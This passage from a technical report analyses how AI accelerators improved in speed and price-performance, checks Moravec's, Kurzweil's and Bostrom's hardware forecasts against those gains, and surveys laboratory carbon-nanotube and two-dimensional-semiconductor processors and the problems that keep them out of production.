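| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain in logarithmic terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 37% |
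| Better manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% |

The shares are logarithmic because the factors multiply. The last factor, sparsity, assumes that at least two of every four numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them, a condition many programs cannot meet. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* also identifies number formats as the largest contribution. NVIDIA has reasons to credit its own designers over its supplier's factories, but the small share for manufacturing fits the failure of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard's rule, halving transistor dimensions once would have brought an eightfold gain at constant power, while three generations of shrinking here brought a 2.5-fold gain.

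In a June 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), NVIDIA's chief scientist William Dally updated the figure to 5,000-fold in twelve years. He again attributed most of the gain to number formats, complex instructions and sparsity, and also credited the packaging of several pieces of silicon as one chip.

This last method gets around a limit on chip size, since the machines that print circuits can expose only a certain area at a time. NVIDIA's largest chips had reached that limit, so since 2024 its top products have joined two such chips with a fast link, and software treats them as one processor. Since 2016 NVIDIA's data-centre chips have also used stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. The first product with stacked memory could move 732 gigabytes per second, over twice as much as the best of the previous generation,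 though it held only half as much data.

Gains per chip overstate the gains for a fixed budget, because two pieces of silicon cost about twice as much as one and stacked memory is expensive. The fastest gains also came partly from changes that designers cannot repeat indefinitely, such as the one-time reduction of number formats from 32 bits to 4.

### How fast the chips improved

For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. They fitted a constant exponential growth rate to each measure, keeping the number format fixed as far as they could.

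| Measure, all data-centre GPUs | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit operations per second | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Price at release | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 |
| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| Memory size per dollar | 9.0% | 8.0 |

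Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPU progress surpassed Moore's law, which is true of the speed of each chip, since it doubled in well under two years. But chip prices rose too, and the number of 16-bit operations per dollar doubled only every two years, the same interval as in Moore's 1975 revision, though Moore was counting components. The best chip of each year improved slightly faster than the average chip, at 68.7% a year, and its price rose by 22.7% a year.

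Most of the growth in computing power after chips hit their power limit came from using less energy for each operation. The best NVIDIA chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, a factor of 6.4, while its 16-bit speed rose more than ten-thousandfold on the fitted trend. The gains were largest in the number formats that AI uses. Performance at 64 bits doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the product line, and has fallen on NVIDIA's latest chips. In 2025 AMD's best chip did 63 times as many 64-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's, although the two were nearly equal at 16 bits.

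Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can do for each byte it can fetch grew by 32.5% a year, or about 160-fold over 18 years. Training a large neural network can still keep the arithmetic units busy, because it mostly uses each number many times before fetching the next, but a program that uses each number only once leaves most of the chip idle.

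All of these are peak speeds from specification sheets. They are based on a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly, and they don't account for software. Release prices are hard to find because big customers negotiate privately, so the group had to leave about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar calculations. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the group used their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. This fairly represents what users had at the time, but the 16-bit trend therefore includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds.

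The same group shows that the number format matters much more in "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang. The company's 2024 version compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 with 20,000 trillion in 2024, a thousandfold gain in eight years. The later figure counts 4-bit operations, including those the chip skips because they involve zeros. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and skipping zeros accounts for another factor of two. Without these changes, the gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years instead of every 0.8. Even that is faster than the long-run trend, because the period begins just before the first tensor cores.

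### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI and computing, measures price-performance by what customers bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it combined estimated sales of 24 accelerators with their prices and peak speeds, then divided the total computing power sold by the total amount spent. A chip that few people bought therefore hardly affects the result. After inflation, the average dollar bought 49% more computing power each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty is large because the data cover only twelve quarters, and the 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year.

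Growth in price-performance was also uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most spending went to one NVIDIA chip, the H100, whose price barely fell. Then spending shifted to a new generation, Blackwell, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. The trend was fitted to three years with only one change of generation, so it could easily look different after the next one.

To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long scores the same. Customers who can switch to shorter numbers have therefore seen performance improve faster than 49% a year.

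The prices cover the accelerator alone. An older series by Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so it includes the connecting hardware. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only to have them made, without the profit margin that NVIDIA's customers pay, which makes their chips look cheaper than NVIDIA's. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300.

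That margin also explains how computing could get cheaper while transistors did not. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors each have 208 billion transistors, made in a variant of the 5-nanometre process. At Bajarin's $5.40 per billion, the silicon costs about $1,100, while Epoch AI's figures imply a price of around $40,000 per processor. Doubling the cost of transistors would add less than 3% to that price. The rest is memory, packaging and above all profit, so competition could lower prices considerably without any improvement in manufacturing.

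Earlier studies found slower progress. Epoch AI's review of GPU price-performance lists doubling times of 2.32 years for ordinary processors and 4.4 years from another series. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) uses 2.5 years for GPUs, based on data collected by 2022. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Epoch AI's database of AI hardware shows raw operations per second growing by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats adding to that. The recent estimates, 1.7 and 2.0 years, count tensor cores and concentrate on data-centre chips, so they are a better guide to AI computing but a worse one to other computing.

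### How much of AI's computing growth came from better chips

Training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If the chips bought for a fixed sum improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, then

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

is the factor left for everything else. It is close to the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI gives for the cost of training. In logarithmic terms, price-performance explains

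log 1.49 / log 5 ≈ 0.25

or about a quarter of the growth. Over five years at these rates, training compute grows about 3,100-fold. Better value for money contributes a factor of 7, and the rest contributes more than 400.

This split is calculated from two datasets, one covering models trained since 2020 and the other covering chips sold since 2023. A company that trained a model in 2024 might have used chips it bought in 2022. The split also depends on how fast price-performance grew, which is uncertain. Growth of 36% a year would explain 19% of the total, and growth of 66% would explain 31%.

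Chip sales alone give almost the same result. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on accelerators rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and performance per dollar again accounts for a quarter of that growth in logarithmic terms.

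A third calculation uses separate trends that Epoch AI fitted to large training runs from 2018 onwards. The speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, these account for 27, 41 and 33% of the growth. The 27% for faster chips is close to the quarter above partly by luck, because it measures speed per chip regardless of price, and chips also became more expensive.

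More chips and longer training both mean paying for more hours of computing. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Robi Rahman compares a Google network that trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,384 in 2024. Training time has less room to grow. Another analysis by Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects training runs for the leading systems to reach that length around 2027.

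The reliance on spending is fairly new. Our World in Data finds that the compute used for individual AI models doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010, which is what a fixed budget would buy if computing per dollar doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. After 2010 it doubled about every six months. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to larger budgets. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all extrapolated a hardware trend, and none of them predicted the large rise in companies' spending on AI computing, which contributed about three times as much to the growth as better chips did.

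### The old hardware dates, checked

Bostrom expected the largest computers to reach his lower brain estimate, 10¹⁴ operations per second, between 2004 and 2008. In June 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L led the TOP500 ranking with 1.37 × 10¹⁴. It combined 65,536 processors running at 700 megahertz, slower than many home computers of the time. He expected computers to reach his upper estimate, 10¹⁷ (2.5 × 10¹⁷ before rounding), between 2015 and 2024. America's Summit was the first to pass 10¹⁷ in the ranking, in June 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure in June 2020. China's Sunway TaihuLight had passed 10¹⁷ in theoretical peak speed in 2016.

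Both of Bostrom's forecasts were correct. From the machine he started with in 1997 to Summit, the fastest computer doubled in speed about every 15 months, in the middle of the 12 to 18 months he assumed. Part of this came from governments paying for larger machines, as they did for AI. Since Summit the doubling time has been about 20 months. The ranking of the fastest computers tests 64-bit arithmetic, which the makers of AI chips now neglect, so it no longer reflects the largest computers for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so if every chip ran at its peak, together they could do 3 × 10²¹, which is 30 million times Moravec's figure for the brain.

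Moravec and Kurzweil also said when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, which tests price-performance directly. By the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on accelerators bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. The conversion has three steps:

1. For $1,000, this is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second.
2. Dividing by 8 gives 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second.
3. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so $1,000 in the money of 1998 is about $2,000 now and buys 3.5 × 10¹⁴.

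The second step gives a slightly high estimate. About half of that quarter's spending went to the GB300, and Epoch AI's figure for this chip seems to be based on its 4-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the closely related B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual two. Correcting for this lowers the final result to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

| Forecast for $1,000 | Predicted date | Outcome in money of 1998 |
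| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ | 2019 to 2029 | Around 2022 in 8-bit operations, early 2025 in 16-bit operations |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 60 to 70 times short at the end of 2025 |

Moravec's forecast was therefore right if an 8-bit or 16-bit operation on an accelerator counts as one of his instructions. He was thinking of general-purpose computers, though, and an accelerator reaches its peak speed only on matrix arithmetic. With 32-bit operations, the same conversion gives 9 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025, just short of his figure. An ordinary processor bought for $1,000 falls much further short. Moravec would probably have accepted the accelerator for vision, the task he based his estimate on, since today's vision programs are neural networks. Although a customer can't buy a fortieth of a $40,000 chip, renting the chip for a fortieth of the time is possible.

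Kurzweil's forecast avoids such problems with definitions because he had specialised neural-network hardware in mind from the start. He expected $1,000 to match a brain in 2023, which required 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That year, $1,000 adjusted for inflation bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of that amount. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the pace Epoch AI reports, $1,000 would buy the full amount in about 2036.

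The shortfall comes mainly from the growth rate. Kurzweil's fitted curve starts at 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. From that point to the end of 2025, actual price-performance doubled about every 1.5 years on average, even with the help of shorter number formats. On the curve, the doubling time falls from 1.2 years at the start of the period to 0.9 years at the end. Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time in recent years is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes 0.9. Computing power for a fixed sum has grown exponentially, as all three forecasters said it would, but without the acceleration that only Kurzweil predicted.

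Moravec's memory forecast did much worse. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for every instruction per second. NVIDIA's B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory and does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which is one byte for every 17,000 operations per second. Holding 100 terabytes takes 370 of these chips, which cost about $15 million.

Ordinary computer memory is cheaper, at roughly $3 a gigabyte in mid-2025. At that price, 100 terabytes cost $300,000, or 150 times the $2,000 that corresponds to Moravec's budget. Retail prices rose above $10 a gigabyte in early 2026, after demand from AI data centres caused a shortage, and 100 terabytes then cost more than $1 million. If memory per dollar improves by 9% a year, as it has on GPUs, even the 150-fold gap will take almost 60 years to close.

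Hard disks did reach the target, at around two cents a gigabyte in 2025, but they are far too slow to replace memory. Reading 100 terabytes once from five large disks in parallel takes most of a day.

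## Carbon nanotube and two-dimensional chips in the laboratory, 1998 to 2026

While silicon chips kept improving, laboratories built working processors from carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional semiconductors, two of the materials proposed to replace silicon. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to take over. Two-dimensional semiconductors, such as molybdenum disulfide, are sheets one to a few atoms thick. These processors run real programs, but they have thousands of transistors, compared with hundreds of billions in an AI accelerator.

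### Why a thinner channel makes a better small switch

The small current that leaks through a transistor when it is off grows as the channel gets shorter. The drain carries a voltage too, and when it sits close to the source, its electric field lowers the barrier that the gate is supposed to control. A standard approximation for how far the drain's influence reaches into the channel is

λ = √[(ε_c / ε_i) × t_c × t_i]

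Here t_c and t_i are the thicknesses of the channel and of the insulator under the gate. The dielectric constants ε_c and ε_i measure how strongly each material responds to an electric field. The gate keeps control of the channel if it is several times longer than λ. Because λ is proportional to the square root of t_c, a channel a quarter as thick allows a gate half as long.

Engineers made silicon channels thinner with fin-shaped transistors, but in a silicon layer only a few nanometres thick, electrons constantly scatter off the rough surfaces and slow down. Molybdenum disulfide forms a sheet three atoms thick with no unused chemical bonds along its surface (Semiconductor Today, 2025), so it stays smooth at a thickness silicon can't usefully reach.

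A nanotube is also thin, and electrons move through it more easily than through an ordinary solid. In an ordinary solid, electrons lose speed through many small deflections, but in a nanotube they can move only forwards or backwards, so small deflections cannot happen, and complete reversals are rare. The same voltage therefore moves charge faster, so a circuit could run at a lower voltage, and use less energy, without losing speed. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) cites projections of a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency over silicon, based on models of nanotube circuits far more advanced than any that exist.

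### From one nanotube to 14,702 transistors

In 1998 Tans, Verschueren and Dekker, at Delft in the Netherlands, described a transistor that used a single carbon nanotube and worked at room temperature. It was only one switch, so it had no clock speed and performed no computing task.

A Stanford group built the first nanotube computer fifteen years later. According to Scientific American's *Carbon Nanotube Computer Hints at Future Beyond Silicon Semiconductors*, it had 178 transistors and worked on one bit at a time. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different point in the program if the result is negative. Repeating this instruction can carry out any calculation, given enough time and memory. The computer ran at one kilohertz, a thousand steps per second, and alternated between counting and sorting numbers.

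In MIT Technology Review's *The first carbon nanotube computer* (2013), Subhasish Mitra, one of the project's leaders, compared the computer's capabilities to those of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. The comparison is fair for the range of programs the two could run, but the 4004 had about 2,300 transistors and a clock some 700 times faster.

The 2019 processor by Hills and colleagues, at MIT and the chip maker Analog Devices, was much more like a commercial chip. It had 14,702 transistors and ran standard 32-bit instructions from RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial processors also use, on 16-bit data. The designers cut the number of registers, which hold the values in use, from 16 to 4. The team tested every type of instruction and ran a program that printed a greeting.

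The processor was tested at 10 kilohertz because the test equipment could not go faster while recording all its channels. Its maximum speed, estimated with design software, was 1.19 megahertz. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* compares the chip's 1.5-micrometre features to those of Intel's 80386 from 1985. The 80386 had 275,000 transistors and ran at 12 to 16 megahertz, so the nanotube processor would have been at least ten times slower even at its estimated maximum.

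Max Shulaker, who led the MIT work, thought nanotube products could be on sale in as few as five years, according to TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes*. That would have been 2024, but commercial processors still use silicon.

Individual nanotube transistors have improved a great deal since then. In 2023 researchers at Peking University made some small enough to space their gates 55 nanometres apart, as in silicon's 10-nanometre generation, and reported that they outperformed silicon transistors of that generation. But complete circuits use much larger devices. *Wafer-scale carbon-based CMOS PDK compatible with silicon-based VLSI design flow* describes a design kit for nanotube circuits with 3-micrometre features, larger than those of the 2019 processor. Nobody has yet built a large circuit from the small, fast transistors, so their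 speed is weak evidence of how a nanotube computer would perform.

The most recent advance is stacking the transistors. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports that a Peking University group placed one kind of nanotube transistor directly on top of the other, so that a pair takes up the area of one. The group built basic logic gates, a four-transistor memory cell and a ring oscillator, a loop of five inverters (ten transistors) that switches back and forth continuously. Silicon manufacturers are also developing stacked transistors, so the method does not by itself give nanotubes a lead.

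### The tensor chip and a claimed 1,700-fold advantage

The nanotube chip closest to AI hardware came from Peking University in July 2024. *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,000 transistors arranged as a grid of small units that multiply and add. Each unit passes its data to the next, so the chip accesses memory less often. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) use the same arrangement. The nanotube chip worked with 2-bit whole numbers, which have only four possible values.

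The group used the chip to run a five-layer neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The chip recognised up to 88% of the digits while using 295 microwatts. That accuracy is low, since a simple linear classifier with no intermediate layers scores about as well. The experiment still shows that nanotube transistors can do a neural network's multiplications accurately enough to be useful.

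The news coverage concentrated on energy. An early version of Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* stated that the chip was 1,700 times as energy-efficient as Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks in devices such as cameras. The editors later withdrew the comparison as a calculation error, without saying what the error was. Google states that the Edge TPU uses 0.5 watts for every trillion operations per second, and dividing 0.5 watts by the nanotube chip's 295 microwatts gives roughly the same number, 1,695. This is a valid efficiency comparison only if the nanotube chip also performed a trillion operations per second.

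Si and colleagues measured a power consumption of 295 microwatts on their real nanotube chip. Their figure of one trillion operations per second per watt came from a simulation of a different chip, an 8-bit design with 180-nanometre features running at 850 megahertz. Google's Edge TPU uses 0.5 watts for each trillion operations per second, or two trillion operations per second per watt, so even the simulated nanotube chip would be half as efficient.

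This comparison is somewhat unfair to nanotubes, because the nanotube design has 180-nanometre features, which silicon manufacturers used around 1999, while Google's chip has much finer ones. Coming within a factor of two of Google's chip with such coarse features would be impressive. Zhiyong Zhang, one of the researchers, claims that nanotube transistors have a tenfold advantage in speed and power over commercial silicon ones, according to Peking University's *China makes breakthrough in next-generation carbon nanotube chips* (2024). Testing that claim on a whole chip would require building the 8-bit design in both nanotubes and silicon, with the same feature size.

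### Processors made of sheets three atoms thick

Two-dimensional processors came later. The largest two-dimensional circuit before 2025 had 115 transistors and came from the Vienna University of Technology in 2017, according to the South China Morning Post. It was a one-bit processor made of molybdenum disulfide.

In April 2025 a group led by Fudan University in Shanghai published *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* in *Nature*. The processor, WUJI, has 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. Semiconductor Today reported that it ran at 1 kilohertz, used 0.43 milliwatts and was demonstrated on two sums, 1946 + 25 and 1971 + 53. WUJI handles 32-bit numbers but adds them one bit at a time to save transistors, so each addition takes at least 32 clock cycles and the chip could do at most about 30 additions a second.

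Some coverage called WUJI a 1-nanometre chip. That figure can only refer to the thickness of the sheet, because the channels are 3,000 nanometres long.

*A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that June, describes a second processor, built at Penn State from molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide. Like the Stanford computer, it has a single instruction. It ran at up to 25 kilohertz, limited by stray capacitance in the circuit.

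Measurements of the Penn State computer suggest that it is less energy-efficient than silicon computers, although CNews' *Китай готовит к запуску серийное производство чипов без кремния* (2026), a Russian report on silicon-free chips, describes it as several times more efficient. Ghosh and colleagues report power in the picowatt range (trillionths of a watt), but it is that low because the circuit rarely switches. Their lowest figure for a switching event is about 100 picojoules. NVIDIA's B300 accelerator does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second on about 1,100 watts, or 0.24 picojoules for a complete operation involving many transistors. One switching event in the Penn State computer therefore took about 400 times as much energy as an operation on the B300. The group's own comparison with advanced silicon was based on a model of how a better version of its computer would perform.

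Chip manufacturers have meanwhile worked on making the transistors smaller. In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, TSMC and ASML, the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, presented two-dimensional transistors with 50 nanometres from one gate to the next, about the same spacing as in TSMC's 5-nanometre silicon process. *ASML, TSMC and Imec scale 2D transistors to 50nm pitch* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the partners made both transistor types that CMOS needs on one 300-millimetre wafer, the standard size for advanced chips, and called this a first at such dimensions in an industry-compatible process. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (Luke James, 2026) gives the share of working devices as 94%. If failures are independent, a circuit of just 100 such transistors would have no faults about once in 500 attempts.

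Yuanjiwei (AtomIC in English), a Shanghai company founded in February 2025 by the Fudan scientist Bao Wenzhong, is trying to go straight to production. In July 2026 it unveiled a pilot line for two-dimensional chips on 8-inch wafers, one size below the 300-millimetre standard. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*, reports that the line covers every step from preparing the material to finishing the chip. The company hopes to use the line to make chips equivalent to 5-nanometre silicon by 2029. Doing so would not require ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which American export controls keep out of China.

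The schedule has already slipped. In January, CNews reported plans for full-scale production in June 2026 and a 5-nanometre equivalent in 2028. By July the company had a pilot line and had moved the 5-nanometre date to 2029. *China launches first 8-inch 2D chip line to bypass EUV limits* (Li, 2026) describes the pilot line as a move to engineering validation and small batches. The January plan also called for matching 90-nanometre silicon, a process from the early 2000s, during 2026. Whether the company does so would be a better guide to its prospects than the 2029 target.

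### Compared with a commercial accelerator

The B300 has 208 billion transistors and runs at roughly 2 gigahertz. The table compares it with the two laboratory processors that have the most complete measurements. The last two columns show each chip's power divided by its transistor count and then by its clock speed.

| Chip | Transistors | Measured clock | Power | Power per transistor | Energy per transistor per cycle |
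| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT nanotube processor, 2019 | 14,702 | 10 kHz | 969 µW | 66 nW | 7 × 10⁻¹² J |
| WUJI, 2025 | 5,900 | 1 kHz | 430 µW | 73 nW | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| NVIDIA B300, 2025 | 208 billion | about 2 GHz | about 1,100 W | 5 nW | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |

The accelerator has 14 million times as many transistors as the MIT processor and 35 million times as many as WUJI. It is also more efficient, though this is harder to see from news reports, which tend to give the laboratory chips' tiny total power. Each transistor in those chips uses more than ten times as much power as one in the accelerator, while switching at most a few thousand times a second. The accelerator's figure also includes the power used by its memory.

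Most of the MIT chip's power was lost to leakage current, which flows at any clock speed. Running the chip at its estimated 1.19 megahertz would spread the leakage over more cycles and shrink the energy gap from a factor of about 2.5 million to about 20,000. Smaller transistors would reduce the gap much further. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the limits of either material, but they do rule out the idea that laboratories already have a more efficient computer that only needs to be manufactured.

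Between 2013 and 2019 the transistor count of nanotube processors doubled about every 11 months. At that pace a nanotube processor would have had about 2.5 million transistors by mid-2026, but the tensor chip of 2024 had 3,000. The earlier rate is a poor basis for expecting nanotube chips to catch up through exponential growth like silicon's, because it comes from only two laboratory demonstrations. A research group publishes a larger circuit when it has solved a problem, and no market pays for one every two years.

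Silicon chips are also improving. In June 2026 IBM announced a way of stacking silicon transistors that would fit nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice the density of its 2021 research chip. Evertiq's *IBM debuts ‘world’s first’ sub-1 nanometer chip technology* (2026) gives projected gains of up to 50% in speed or 70% in energy efficiency. This work is also still research, and the circuit IBM demonstrated was an inverter. But IBM is building on a silicon industry that already produces chips with billions of working transistors.

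### What has kept the new materials out of processors

Whether a nanotube is a semiconductor depends on the direction in which its sheet of carbon is rolled. About a third of the tubes from ordinary production are metallic. A metallic tube conducts regardless of the voltage on the transistor's gate, so the transistor never switches off properly. Hills and colleagues calculated that a circuit with a million logic gates would need 99.999999% semiconducting tubes, while the best available material was about 99.99% pure.

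They got around the difference through circuit design. A metallic tube shifts a gate's output voltage away from 0 or 1, and whether the next gate still reads it correctly depends on the kinds of gate in the pair. The team combined measurements from 2,000 transistors into about a million pairs of gates. When both gates were of the same kind, more than 99.99% of the pairs tolerated the metallic tubes, compared with 97% for one of the mixed pairings. By avoiding the vulnerable pairings, the designers lowered the required purity to 99.99%, but increased energy use and delay by up to 10% and area by up to 20%. Their processor contains over ten million tubes, so about a thousand of them are probably metallic.

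Five years later, Si and colleagues reported a purity of 99.9999%, which leaves a hundredth as many metallic tubes. Purity is now a manageable problem for a circuit of a million gates, but an accelerator has tens of thousands of times as many, and nobody has shown that the same design rules would be enough.

Tubes also stick together in bundles. The MIT team removed the bundles by coating the wafer so that single tubes stayed attached, then shaking the bundles loose with ultrasound in a solvent. This reduced the number of bundles by a factor of more than 250 without changing the density of single tubes.

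Placing the tubes at the right spacing is harder. For the 2013 computer, the Stanford group grew them on quartz, which aligned 99.5% of them, according to Physics World, and designed the circuit so that misaligned tubes did no harm. The 2019 processor used tubes deposited from a liquid at 40 to 60 per micrometre, which is plenty for a large transistor. But a transistor 25 nanometres wide would get one or two tubes on average, and if they landed at random, more than a quarter of such transistors would get none. Quadrupling the density would cut that share to about 0.7%, which is still far too many, so a dense chip needs regular spacing as well as more tubes.

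Small transistors will also differ more from one another. Transistors in the MIT processor average about 700 tubes each, so the number varies randomly by about 4%. With five tubes per transistor, it would vary by 45%. Designers would have to raise the voltage to allow for the weak transistors, as they do with silicon, and would lose some of the energy savings expected from nanotubes. The uniformity the MIT team reported, with all 14,400 gates working on one test chip, is therefore weak evidence about transistors of modern size.

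Two-dimensional sheets avoid the counting problem, since a sheet covers the whole channel, but they also have defects. In the WUJI project, 99.92% of the transistors worked. If failures were independent, about 40% of the 64-bit registers, which had 1,152 transistors each, should have had no faulty transistors, but only 7% worked. The team blamed a cleanroom below industrial standard and unstable tools, both of which should be better in a factory. For half of all chips with 208 billion transistors to be free of faults, no more than one transistor in 300 billion could fail. Manufacturers can tolerate more failures by switching off faulty parts of a chip, but WUJI's rate of one in 1,250 is still very far from what they would need.

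Current must also enter the channel from metal contacts, and smaller contacts resist it more. In a short transistor, this resistance can cancel the benefit of a fast channel. Hills and colleagues listed contact resistance among the things to improve to make their processor faster. Researchers at Stanford and Chalmers in Sweden found a partial solution for atom-thick sheets in 2026. According to ETN's *Ruotsalaistutkijat kavensivat transistorikanavan 25 nanometriin*, they narrowed the channel to 25 nanometres but left the sheet wide under the contacts, in the shape of a dog bone. The narrow transistors worked as well as much wider ones. Those made with tungsten disulfide carried over a hundred times as much current as earlier devices of the kind, which the researchers credit to better contacts and better material.

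CMOS uses both n-type transistors, which carry current as electrons, and p-type transistors, which carry it as "holes", or missing electrons. Circuits with only one type waste power because current flows through some of their gates even at rest. Nanotubes exposed to air tend to be p-type, and the 2013 computer had only p-type transistors. Earlier methods of making n-type nanotube transistors used chemicals that react with air or that silicon factories prohibit. Hills and colleagues instead used titanium contacts and a coating of hafnium oxide, whose oxygen content they adjusted to push electrons into the tube. Molybdenum disulfide tends to be n-type, and WUJI has only n-type transistors. Penn State and imec made p-type transistors by adding a second material, tungsten diselenide or tungsten disulfide. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready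 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports the imec work. Adding a second material makes CMOS possible but doubles the number of delicate films the factory has to handle.

### The case for adding layers to silicon

The strongest reason for optimism is that nanotubes may be useful without replacing silicon. Making silicon transistors takes temperatures above 1,000 °C, which would destroy any metal wiring already on the chip, so manufacturers have to build the transistors first and add the wiring on top. Nanotubes also form at high temperatures, but manufacturers can make them separately and deposit them on the chip from a liquid. The MIT process never went above 325 °C, which let the team put wiring both under and over the transistors. The same process could in principle add nanotube circuits on top of a finished silicon chip, whose wiring survives up to about 400 °C.

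In 2014 Shulaker's group combined silicon transistors, nanotube transistors and memory in a single stack. In 2017 it described a stacked chip with more than two million nanotube transistors, although most of them served as gas sensors, which tolerate variation much better than a processor does. Stacking is attractive for AI because memory built directly over the arithmetic units could have far more connections to them than memory beside the chip, which would make access to memory faster.

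Two-dimensional sheets are further from use on finished silicon. WUJI's makers heated the molybdenum source to 700 °C and grew the sheet on sapphire. A manufacturer would have to grow the sheet on the silicon at a lower temperature, or grow it elsewhere and move a film three atoms thick onto the wafer without tearing it.

The other argument for optimism is that both materials now fit into existing factories, so neither needs a separate industry. Hills and colleagues designed their processor with the software that silicon designers use, and chose only materials and processes that commercial silicon plants accept. By 2019 DARPA, the American defence research agency, had begun to introduce the team's methods at an experimental factory. Beihang University's *Beihang-PKU joint team unveils a new post-treatment strategy for carbon-based devices* (March 2026) reports that exposing finished nanotube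 transistors to gamma rays improves them, and presents the step as suitable for commercial factories. For two-dimensional materials, the best sign is probably that TSMC and ASML are involved in the imec work, since those companies would have to adopt them.

The size of the gain from switching is less clear. *A Valuable and Low-Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node* estimates that two-dimensional transistors would let future chips run 28 to 36% faster than silicon at the same power. If customers got that much more computing for their money, the gain would equal seven to nine months of the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI found for accelerators. The tenfold gain that researchers project for nanotubes would equal almost six years. Either would be a one-time gain, and a forecast that relies on a successor to silicon to continue the exponential for decades holds only if the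 new transistors keep improving after they arrive. Silicon transistors kept improving mainly because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a channel that is already one molecule thick cannot get any thinner.

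## What more computing power solved and what needed new methods, 2005 to 2026

The world's fastest computer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, and no general AI followed. Either the estimate was too low, or the hardware was sufficient and nobody knew what program to run on it. Drexler and Kurzweil had proposed getting the program by copying a brain. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, led two large attempts to simulate one.

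### Two attempts to copy a brain

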